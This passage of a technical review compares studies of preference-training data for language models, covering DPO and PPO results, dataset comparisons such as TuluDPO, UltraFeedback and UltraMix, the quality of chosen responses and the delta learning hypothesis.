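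The averages for the four kinds of data, taken over the algorithms, range from 45.9 to 81.0, while those for the four algorithms, taken over the data, range from 58.0 to 65.7. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the adaptation strategy "often matters more than the alignment objective", and these averages support this conclusion for this task.

Most of the advantage comes from the synthetic pairs, in which a larger teacher model wrote the chosen response and the rejected one was the original reference summary. Without that row, scores vary by 14.5 points across datasets and 11.1 across algorithms. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's summaries alone reached 83.4, higher than any algorithm in the table, so preference training did not improve on it. The gain seems to come from imitating a stronger model, but the models trained on synthetic pairs wrote much less varied summaries.

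An unsuccessful training run can distort this kind of comparison. On the safety task with OLMo 3 7B, two of the PPO models scored 49.5% and 48.6% safe, against 48.2% for the untrained base model. Runs like these increase the measured effect of the algorithm, but they probably reflect failed training.

*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (October 2026) contains a narrower experiment that crosses data and algorithm, in which the task is to imitate how a particular person writes book reviews.

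The experiments in that paper took the rejected review either from another real customer or from a language model. DPO's reviews overlapped more with the person's real review when the rejected reviews came from other customers, with a ROUGE-1 score of 0.360 against 0.332 for generated ones. A rival method called CoPE did slightly better with generated reviews, at 0.341 against 0.333. The better source of rejected reviews therefore depended on the algorithm, though the differences are small and come from a single task.

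None of these experiments is as broad as the Tülu 2 grid. Yeh and Li used four separate datasets but no algorithm that generates responses during training. Wang and colleagues crossed DPO and PPO with two sets of labels for the same text, and Karouzos and colleagues varied the domain of the data within each of three tasks. Computing time is one obstacle, since PPO took Wang and colleagues 50 machine-hours and DPO took 16. Some researchers also have methodological reasons not to vary both data and algorithm. Djuhera and colleagues used only DPO in their study of datasets because they think that what a dataset needs depends heavily on the training method, and that this makes comparisons across methods hard to interpret.

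## Changing the dataset while the algorithm stays fixed

An experiment with one algorithm can cover many more datasets in the same computing time than one that tests every dataset with several algorithms. *When Data is the Algorithm*, which Djuhera and colleagues released in November 2025 and presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, compares five open datasets using DPO with fixed settings in every run. Despite the paper's title, the results show only how much the data matter under DPO, not whether they matter more than the algorithm.

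### Five open datasets and one DPO recipe

The five datasets differ a great deal in size and purpose.

- TuluDPO has 272,898 pairs on general subjects, with UltraFeedback among its sources. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, describe how they assembled it for Ai2's Tülu 3 models.
- ORPO, a dataset that shares its name with a loss, has 44,218 pairs from several open collections.
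- UltraFeedback has about 60,000 pairs.
- HelpSteer has 10,681 prompts, with human ratings of the responses. Djuhera and colleagues turned the average ratings into pairs.
- Code-Preference-Pairs has more than 55,000 pairs. In each, the chosen response is a working program with comments, and the rejected one contains bugs that its makers inserted on purpose.

Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the Tülu 3 example answers. They then ran DPO for one pass over each dataset and scored the models on 14 benchmarks, 12 from the Open LLM Leaderboards (public rankings of open models) and two for coding. None of the benchmarks tests safety or uses a judge model.

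Each cell below shows the Llama score, then the Qwen score. The middle columns show the average of the published scores in each benchmark group, with TruthfulQA in the knowledge group.

| Dataset | Knowledge | Reasoning | Common sense | Instruction following | Math | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 41.4 / 49.6 | 45.6 / 51.8 | 68.4 / 67.0 | 72.5 / 68.1 | 44.1 / 53.7 | 50.6 / 64.3 | 50.1 / 56.6 |
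| TuluDPO | 44.7 / 50.6 | 46.8 / 51.9 | 70.1 / 67.8 | 80.4 / 78.0 | 51.1 / 60.0 | 56.8 / 71.2 | 54.0 / 59.6 |
| ORPO | 43.0 / 50.2 | 47.5 / 51.7 | 67.2 / 66.6 | 71.7 / 73.0 | 51.2 / 59.6 | 53.1 / 68.9 | 52.1 / 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 42.5 / 50.6 | 46.3 / 52.2 | 68.9 / 67.3 | 71.6 / 75.7 | 48.6 / 57.1 | 52.0 / 67.0 | 51.4 / 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 41.6 / 49.4 | 44.9 / 51.7 | 68.7 / 66.6 | 73.9 / 70.2 | 45.9 / 54.8 | 51.0 / 66.1 | 50.4 / 57.0 |
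| Code-Preference-Pairs | 43.4 / 49.7 | 40.9 / 51.2 | 61.7 / 65.9 | 69.9 / 71.1 | 45.7 / 54.3 | 60.6 / 75.0 | 50.2 / 58.1 |

TuluDPO has the highest overall average on both models. Its biggest gain is in instruction following, where it adds 8 points to Llama and 10 to Qwen. Code-Preference-Pairs scores highest in coding. ORPO and TuluDPO are nearly tied in math, and in reasoning ORPO scores highest on Llama and UltraFeedback on Qwen. The overall averages of the best and worst datasets differ by 3.8 points on Llama and 2.5 on Qwen.

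An overall average is a poor measure of a specialized dataset's effects. On Llama, Code-Preference-Pairs raised the two coding scores by 10 points and lowered the other 12 benchmark scores by an average of 1.6, so the overall score barely changed. On Qwen, it raised coding scores by almost 11 points with no average loss on the other benchmarks. It also raised Llama's TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 56.2, nearly as large a gain as TuluDPO produced. That gain is hard to interpret as evidence of greater honesty, because pairs of computer programs have little to do with the popular misconceptions TruthfulQA tests, and Qwen gained only half a point.

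TuluDPO had two advantages that have little to do with the quality of its pairs. First, with 128 pairs per update and a single pass through the data, a model trained on TuluDPO receives about 2,130 updates, while one trained on HelpSteer receives about 83, so HelpSteer's small effect may be the result of short training. Second, Lambert and colleagues had chosen the TuluDPO mixture for its scores on a set of development benchmarks, eight of which are among the 14 that Djuhera and colleagues used.

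TuluDPO's lead holds up on other starting models. Djuhera and colleagues repeated the comparison on six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had fine-tuned them on other example answers. TuluDPO was the best of the five datasets on all six, raising the SFT model's score by 1.3 to 4.3 points. The second-best dataset is unclear, because the averages for ORPO and UltraFeedback are swapped between the paper's summary table and its detailed tables.

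### Labels that a reward model disputes

Djuhera and colleagues also scored every response with FsfairX, a public reward model built on Llama 3 8B. The chosen response scored higher than the rejected one in only 70% to 80% of the pairs in TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. The share was higher in Code-Preference-Pairs, where a deliberate bug makes the worse response easier to identify.

This doesn't mean that 20% to 30% of the labels are wrong. The reward model makes errors too, and OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another only about as often as the reward model agrees with the labels. Many of the disputed pairs are probably close calls. In HelpSteer the two responses tend to have nearly equal rewards, and UltraFeedback sometimes gives the chosen and rejected responses the same rating, which makes the choice between them arbitrary. FsfairX isn't a fully independent check, since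 its developers trained it partly on UltraFeedback. That probably raised the agreement, if it had any effect.

Clean labels also don't guarantee good results, since the dataset with the highest agreement came last on Llama. On a newer dataset, HelpSteer3, Djuhera and colleagues dropped every pair that the reward model ranked in the opposite order. This raised the two leaderboard averages by 0.4 to 0.5 points on Llama and by 0.3 on Qwen. Keeping only the pairs with the widest gaps in reward lowered all four averages.

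### UltraMix

The researchers used their annotations to build a new mixture, called UltraMix, from the same five datasets. They kept pairs with a well-written prompt that was not very easy and a chosen response that had a higher reward than the rejected one. Next they dropped pairs whose chosen response was in the bottom quarter of its dataset by reward (for Code-Preference-Pairs, they kept only the top fifth) and removed duplicate prompts. This left 170,000 pairs. The first version did worse than TuluDPO in coding and on IFEval, so they added 17,000 math and coding pairs, and then 3,000 pairs with information-seeking and reasoning prompts.

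| Training data | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| With more math and coding | 187,000 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| With more information seeking and reasoning | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The final version of the dataset is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, yet models trained on it score higher, by 2.1 points for Llama, 2.5 for Qwen, and 1.1 to 1.9 for the six other models. Training on it also involves fewer updates, so longer training can't explain the lead. About 81% of its pairs come from TuluDPO, so most of the improvement probably comes from leaving out the rest of TuluDPO.

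The filters seem to work only in combination. When Djuhera and colleagues left out the check on the order of the two rewards, the scores fell to 52.9 and 58.8, below TuluDPO's. No single filter beat TuluDPO.

The gain may be somewhat inflated, because Djuhera and colleagues decided which pairs to add after seeing where the first version was weak, and they reported the final scores on the same 14 benchmarks. The last step raised 13 of the 14 scores on both models, which seems like a large effect for 3,000 extra pairs (1.6% of the data), but the published shares imply that it changed more pairs than that. The number from TuluDPO rose by about 12,000 and the number from UltraFeedback fell by about 9,000, perhaps because removing duplicates replaced one dataset's version of a prompt with the other's. Djuhera and colleagues credit the instruction-following prompts, but this is hard to check because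 math makes up 5.3% of TuluDPO's prompts in one of their tables and 16.7% in another.

### Fourteen datasets on Tülu 2 13B

In 2024, before running the Tülu 2 grid, Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on 14 datasets, capping each at 500,000 pairs. Two of the 14 are versions of UltraFeedback, one labeled using a single overall rating and the other using the average of separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness.

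| Dataset | Pairs | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, separate ratings | 60,908 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall rating | 60,908 | 46.5 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 43.2 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 46.5 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
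| StackExchange | 500,000 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Capybara | 7,563 | 46.4 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 46.1 | 57.2 |
| Orca Pairs | 12,859 | 46.0 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| SHP-2 | 500,000 | 40.3 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| PRM800k | 6,949 | 46.6 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 43.4 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | 19,465 | 43.4 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| None (SFT model) | – | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
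| AlpacaFarm, human labels | 9,686 | 43.3 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 20,465 | 45.9 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 34,269 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

The averages run from 51.5 to 61.0, a much wider range than Djuhera and colleagues found among their five datasets. Five of the 14 datasets left the average within half a point of the SFT model's.

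Factuality hardly changed. The SFT model scored 55.4, and every preference-trained model scored between 54.7 and 55.7. Ivison and colleagues conclude that preference training on such data improves chat skills and style but is poor at teaching new facts. Gains were larger in truthfulness and instruction following, where the best models scored more than 8 points above the SFT model. Ivison and colleagues used a version of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA prompts, so leaked test questions do not explain its truthfulness gain.

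Safety scores mostly stayed near 92, but the Chatbot Arena data lowered them from 91.8 to 67.3 (2023 release) and 58.1 (2024 release). The 2023 release otherwise did quite well. Only UltraFeedback beat it in instruction following, and it would have the fourth-highest average of the 14 if safety were excluded. The benchmarks that Djuhera and colleagues used would probably not have revealed the damage.

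Switching from one of these datasets to another usually changes the average score more than switching to PPO, which gained 0.7 points on average in the Tülu 2 grid. The averages differ by more than 0.7 points in 72 of the 91 possible pairs of datasets. But nine of the 14 averages lie between 56.2 and 58.1, and the difference between two datasets in that group is often smaller than the gain from PPO.

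### Effects of dataset size

Ivison and colleagues cut StackExchange, HH-RLHF and Nectar to 60,908 pairs each for the grid. Comparing the DPO runs on the full and reduced datasets shows what the extra pairs contributed.

| Dataset | Pairs | Coding | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| | 60,908 | 42.4 | 56.2 | 46.7 | 56.7 |
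| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| | 60,908 | 44.2 | 60.0 | 46.6 | 57.8 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 43.2 | 68.2 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| | 60,908 | 39.0 | 68.1 | 48.4 | 58.4 |

Reducing the size of StackExchange lowered its truthfulness score by 11.2 points, which would have moved it from fourth place in the sweep to twelfth, slightly below the SFT model. HH-RLHF lost half as much and Nectar almost nothing. All three datasets gave better instruction following at the smaller size, so the net effect on the average was small. Using more than eight times as many StackExchange pairs raised the average by 1.1 points.

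A larger dataset usually also means more updates, so these runs don't show whether the model benefited from more varied pairs or from longer training. Lambert and colleagues came closer to separating the two, and their results suggest that new prompts help more than new pairings of existing responses. When they added pairs with new prompts, several benchmarks improved. When they expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by forming new pairs from the four responses to each prompt, the average score stayed about the same, and scores on GSM8K, AlpacaEval and the reading test DROP fell slightly.

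Size is also a poor guide when comparing datasets. HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs, scored as well as HH-RLHF, with 158,530, and StackExchange, with 500,000.

### Mixing datasets for Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues built the Tülu 3 preference data by combining sources and keeping whatever raised the average score on their development benchmarks. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on each of 14 mixtures, using a version of DPO that corrects for response length. The average scores ranged from 60.5 to 62.3.

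Most single ingredients changed the score very little. One mixture, with pairs built from the SFT prompts and two sources of prompts containing explicit constraints, such as a word limit, scored 61.59. Adding new responses to UltraFeedback's prompts raised this by 0.24, adding unused prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised it by 0.17, and adding a dataset called Daring Anteater lowered it by 0.30. When Lambert and colleagues trained the 8B SFT model with five random seeds, the average scores differed by up to 0.3. If DPO runs vary as much, none of these three changes can be distinguished from chance, although the full range of 1.7 points can.

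The released 8B mixture appears to be the second-best of the 14, at 61.99. It also includes a set of about 20,000 pairs that improved IFEval. Similar sets for math and code did not improve their own target scores and slightly lowered the average.

The best mixture beat UltraFeedback alone by 1.8 points on the 8B model and 3.3 on the 70B model. Lambert and colleagues suspect the gap is wider at 70B because most of UltraFeedback's responses come from models less capable than the one they were training.

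A comparison of datasets can be unfair even when the settings are held fixed. Lambert and colleagues tried two mixtures on an earlier version of the 70B model at the same two learning rates, among others.

| Learning rate | Earlier mixture | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 72.7 | 71.1 |
| 0.0000002 | 71.2 | 74.4 |

The earlier mixture is better by 1.6 points at the higher learning rate, and the best mixture is better by 3.2 points at the lower one. Mixture and learning rate each have a main effect of about 0.8 points, while their interaction is 4.8. Some of this may be noise, since the 70B SFT model varied by 2.6 points across three seeds. But a study that fixed the learning rate at the higher value, as Djuhera and colleagues did for most of their models, would have ranked the earlier mixture above the best one.

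### Why good datasets score alike

The best and worst of the 14 datasets tried on Tülu 2 differ by 9.5 points. The gap is 4.8 points without the two Chatbot Arena releases and 1.8 among the top three. The Tülu 3 mixtures, which Lambert and colleagues assembled from sources they already thought promising, differ by at most 1.7 points on a different set of benchmarks.

A bad preference dataset can lower a model's scores more than a good one can raise them. The SFT model already scored 91.8 in safety, so the best dataset could add only 1.3 points, while the worst lowered the score by 33.7. Preference training doesn't change factuality. Once a developer has ruled out datasets that do damage, the remaining gains are mainly in truthfulness and instruction following.

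Good datasets also share much of their content. UltraFeedback is part of TuluDPO, and TuluDPO makes up most of UltraMix. The Tülu 3 mixtures have a common base of over 116,000 pairs, so adding a source of 10,000 or 20,000 pairs changes only a small part of the training data. Even datasets with no pairs in common probably express many of the same preferences, such as for complete, on-topic answers. DPO's gradient on a pair shrinks once the model ranks the two responses correctly, so a pair that repeats a preference the model has already learned has little effect. This would also explain why new pairings of UltraFeedback's responses didn't help.

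Average scores can hide differences between datasets. On Qwen, ORPO and UltraFeedback differ by only 0.1 points overall, but UltraFeedback is 2.7 points ahead in instruction following and ORPO is 2.6 points ahead in math. The choice between them matters to a developer who needs one of those skills.

How well a dataset works also depends on the model being trained. UltraFeedback was the best of the 14 for a 13B model based on Llama 2, but for a 70B model based on Llama 3.1 it scored 3.3 points below the best mixture. A dataset whose responses came from older models can go from a good choice to a poor one as starting models improve.

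## Which property of the preference data matters

Two datasets usually differ in their prompts, responses, labels and size at once, so a developer cannot learn what to look for in a new one by ranking whole datasets. Some researchers have kept DPO fixed and changed one property of the pairs at a time. They disagree about whether the labels, the quality of the chosen responses, or the gap in quality between the two responses in a pair has the largest effect.

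### Responses from strong, middling and weak models

Ivison and colleagues wanted to know why UltraFeedback did so well in their comparison of 14 datasets. It contains responses from 17 language models, which GPT-4 rated, with averages from 4.50 for GPT-4's own responses to 2.57 for Falcon 40B's. The researchers sorted the models into three groups by average rating and built 10,000 pairs from each group. In each pair, the chosen response was the group's highest-rated answer to the prompt, and the rejected one was a random lower-rated answer. They then trained Tülu 2 13B on each set.

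| Training pairs | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 56.6 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Strong models only | 58.9 | 47.6 | 57.3 |
| Middle models only | 60.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Weak models only | 60.5 | 46.2 | 57.5 |
| All of UltraFeedback (60,908 pairs) | 69.3 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

Pairs of responses from weak models such as Pythia 12B worked about as well as pairs from GPT-4 and similarly strong models. Ivison and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's judgments of which response is better matter more than the strength of the models that wrote the responses.

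The experiment supports the part about strength better than the part about labels. The three averages differ by 0.8 points, not much more than the half point between two apparently identical runs in the same paper. But all three sets use GPT-4's ratings, so the experiment didn't vary the labels. The closest test of the labels is the sweep's comparison of the two full UltraFeedback versions, where the averaged separate ratings gave 61.0 and the single overall rating gave 60.3. That 0.7-point difference is no larger than the effect of the models' strength.

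The grouping may also have hidden an effect. Average ratings span about 0.4 points in the strong group and about 1.1 in the weak group. The weak pairs had worse chosen responses but probably also wider gaps between chosen and rejected responses, and the two effects could have cancelled out. None of the three sets contains a pair in which a GPT-4 response beats a Pythia response, while the full dataset has many. This might partly explain why training on the full dataset gained 4.2 points over the SFT model and training on the subsets gained at most 1.3, though the full dataset is also six times as large.

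Ivison and colleagues also split UltraFeedback by the source of its prompts. Average scores after training on each of the six sources ranged from 56.7 to 58.9. Five of the sources were each best in at least one category, though the paper reports that all six were. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose 811 prompts gave a truthfulness score of 55.7, below the SFT model's. The sources range in size from 811 to almost 21,000 pairs, and the two with about 10,000 each scored within half a point of each other. Still, Flan V2 gave the highest truthfulness score (62.4) and ShareGPT the highest instruction-following score (50.3), which favors a varied set of prompts.

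### The quality of the chosen response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the chosen responses set the limit on what DPO can achieve. Suppose that the chosen responses to a prompt come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from a distribution $\pi_l$. The policy with the lowest possible DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

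DPO raises the probability of responses that are more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the rejected distribution $\pi_l$ and the reference distribution $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel. The trained model then reproduces the chosen distribution $\pi_w$ exactly, so its responses are no better than the chosen ones. On this account, the rejected responses matter less, because a kind of response that is rare among the chosen ones already has a ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ near zero, and making it more common among the rejected ones changes little.

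The formula is correct under its assumptions, but the limit depends on $\beta$ being 1. Suppose a prompt has only good and poor responses. Half of the reference model's responses are good, as are half of the rejected responses and 60% of the chosen ones. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model writes good responses 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power, and the share of good responses becomes 98%. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the formula allows a model to become better than its chosen responses.

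Pan and colleagues also state that DPO does not change the probability of a response that appears in no pair, which cannot be true in general for a softmax. As with Xu and colleagues' theorem, only the weaker point about coverage holds.

The researchers started with the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. They collected several responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with a public reward model, and labeled five per prompt as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then varied one response in each preference pair while holding the other fixed. The reported scores are averages over three random seeds.

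| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | | 12.7 | 46.8 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 79.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 79.3 |

Replacing the best chosen responses with low-quality ones lowers the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, while replacing the worst rejected responses with high-quality ones lowers it by 2.9. The chosen side also matters more for TruthfulQA and MMLU, but the rejected side has a slightly larger effect on IFEval and GSM8K. Pan and colleagues report no steady trend as the rejected responses change, but on UltraFeedback, scores on three of the five benchmarks (AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval) fall at every step as the rejected responses improve. They repeated the experiment on 4,603 prompts from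 Open Assistant 2, a dataset of conversations, and found a similar but weaker pattern, though every model scored below the SFT model on IFEval.

This design can't fully separate the effect of the chosen response's quality from the effect of the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, because improving the chosen response also widens its gap to a fixed rejected one. Pan and colleagues therefore built six more datasets from UltraFeedback with controlled gaps. The rewards below are the reward model's scores, and a less negative number is better.

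| Mean reward of chosen responses | Mean gap to rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 | 76.9 | 81.2 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 | 76.5 | 81.3 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 | 75.1 | 80.5 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 | 74.2 | 80.8 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 | 73.8 | 80.5 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 | 72.3 | 78.0 |

On AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval, training on chosen responses with higher reward always led to higher scores. When the chosen responses were identical, a wider reward gap between chosen and rejected responses added only 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. When the gaps were nearly equal, better chosen responses added 8.7 and 7.1 points. These results are the strongest evidence for Pan and colleagues' view. They also cite a gain of 3.0 to 4.6 points from a wider gap, but this overstates the gap's effect because the chosen responses in the datasets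 they compare also differ in reward.

Their last theoretical result is that, for small $\beta$, DPO is approximately supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses plus a KL penalty when the chosen response is fixed and the model in training writes the rejected one. Pushing a model away from its own typical output has no effect on average, so only the push towards the chosen responses remains. In a test on UltraFeedback, the two methods scored similarly. DPO got 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 58.0 on TruthfulQA, while fine-tuning got 35.8 and 57.1. Ordinary DPO with the worst stored responses as the rejected ones reached 62.2 on TruthfulQA and was about 3 points ahead on IFEval. So rejected responses can teach a model something that it does not learn by imitating the chosen ones.

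### Weak pairs that improve a stronger model

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that preference pairs written by weak models can improve a stronger model, even when the chosen responses are no better than what the stronger model can already write. They claim that supervised fine-tuning on such responses does not help the model, or makes it worse, but that preference training on the pairs raises it above the level of the chosen responses. On their account, the model learns from the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair, which they call the delta.

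They first removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models with a Chatbot Arena rating near or above that of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. They then trained that model and the stronger Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the remaining pairs, once with supervised fine-tuning on only the chosen responses and once with DPO. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | SFT on chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
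|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The two methods have very different effects, though the gains from DPO are small. Fine-tuning the 8B model on the weak responses lowered its IFEval score from 78.2 to 59.9, while DPO raised it to 81.1.

In a toy experiment, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. After supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings beat one with two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels brought the number down to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1. DPO learned to add headings, but the pairs contained no information about when to stop.

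Pan and colleagues' formula predicts this kind of overshoot. Suppose a model writes good responses 70% of the time and is trained on pairs in which 60% of the chosen responses and 50% of the rejected ones are good. Imitating the chosen responses would pull the model down towards 60%, but the DPO optimum is 78% with $\beta = 1$ and 99% with $\beta = 0.1$.

#### Replacing the Tülu 3 preference data

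Geng and colleagues then tried to match a full-scale dataset. The Tülu 3 team had collected responses from models as large as 72 billion parameters and had GPT-4o rate them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the SFT model, but had one small model write all the chosen responses and the next smaller model in the same family write all the rejected ones, with no judge. The benchmark averages below cover 11 tests. Jailbreak resistance is the average of three tests of whether a model withstands prompts designed to trick it into unsafe answers.

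| Preference pairs | Benchmark average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Average after DPO | Jailbreak resistance after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu 3 8B SFT) | – | 57.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 74.7 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | – | 63.0 | 79.1 |

Preference pairs from two small Qwen models worked as well as the Tülu 3 data. But Qwen 2.5 3B is "weak" only on average. It beats the Tülu 3 SFT model on 7 of the 11 benchmarks, including MATH, where it scores 63.1 against 31.2, so some of the gain could come from learning what a better model does. Pairs from Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B are a cleaner test, because those models score only 66.2 and 39.2 on GSM8K, yet training on their pairs raised the Tülu model's score from 76.0 to 79.8. The IFEval result for the 3B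 pairs is also convincing, since the Tülu model improved from 71.3 to 78.6 although Qwen 2.5 3B itself scores 64.0.

The last column shows that training on a delta can make a model easier to jailbreak. Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, and Geng and colleagues suggest that the Tülu model learned this weakness too. That doesn't explain the Llama pairs, where the chosen responses came from the more resistant model and resistance still fell by 8 points. Since the Tülu 3 data caused a similar loss, Geng and colleagues also suspect the prompts that all the datasets share. For a developer, a dataset that raises average capability by 6 points but lowers jailbreak resistance by 15 is a tradeoff.

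#### How large the gap has to be

Geng and colleagues measured the effect of the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses using all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger model in each pair wrote the chosen response. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. Performance after DPO rose with the gap in average rating up to about 0.55 and then leveled off. The Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve.

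The quality of the chosen responses also mattered, up to a point. Chosen responses from Qwen 1.5B, a much weaker model than the one in training, gave smaller gains than the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses would predict. Once the chosen responses were about as good as the model's own, better ones added little. With supervised fine-tuning, results kept improving as the responses got better, but fine-tuning on responses from the 72B model still gave smaller gains than DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model.

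Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse than it was before training. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses and a 14B or 32B model wrote the rejected ones. The probabilities of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO was teaching the model to avoid responses much better than its own. This is a plausible reason not to pair two very good responses.

#### A theorem for a simpler model

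Geng and colleagues prove the hypothesis for logistic regression, in which a model is a vector $\theta$ that sorts inputs into two classes. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and the true one, $\theta^*$. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of this angle for the student, the teacher that supplies the chosen labels and the weaker teacher that supplies the rejected ones. On average, preference training moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' vectors, each scaled to length 1. The part of this difference that points towards $\theta^*$ has size $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive however bad both teachers are. Training starts to improve the student if

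$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\nu \;>\; 0$$

where $\nu$ measures how far the difference between the teachers also points along the student's existing errors. The useful part grows with the gap and shrinks as the student gets better. In many dimensions, two unrelated error directions are almost perpendicular, so $\nu$ is close to zero for most teachers. For an 80% accurate student and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs work once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

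The assumption that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's is weak because language models learn from much of the same web text and probably share many mistakes, which would make $\nu$ larger. Even in the theorem, the student improves only if training stops before it starts to learn the teachers' errors.

### How far the findings conflict

Pan and colleagues and Geng and colleagues both trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, so the starting model can't explain why the first paper favors the quality of the chosen response and the second favors the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The papers probably differ partly because their data covered different ranges of quality and gap size. Geng and colleagues found that the gap stops mattering above a certain size, and that the quality of the chosen responses stops mattering once it matches the model's own. All of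 Pan and colleagues' datasets had a sizable gap, perhaps above that size. Many of their chosen responses came from 2023 models and may have been worse than what Tülu 3 can write, in which case quality would still have mattered. The two papers measured quality on different scales, so this explanation can't be checked from their published numbers.

The two papers' benchmarks also differ. In the comparisons with nearly equal gaps, Pan and colleagues find that better chosen responses add 7 to 9 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 0.7 to 3.1 points on MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K. Geng and colleagues report an average over 11 benchmarks. An 8-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 raises that average by only 0.7 points, so the effect that dominates Pan and colleagues' main table would hardly show in it.

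One result conflicts with the idea that the quality of the chosen responses limits performance. GPT-4o rated the chosen responses in the Tülu 3 data at 4.44 out of 5 on average, against 3.98 for those of Qwen 3B. Yet training on the Tülu 3 data led to a lower AlpacaEval 2 score, 32.8 against 36.1.

The labels determine the direction in which the model learns, so they matter a lot if they are wrong on average. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own responses over those of its 3B sibling, its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, it fell to 63.2. Labels that are right most of the time seem to be enough. GPT-4o agreed with the rule "the larger model wrote the better response" on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels for all the pairs gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the rule's labels.

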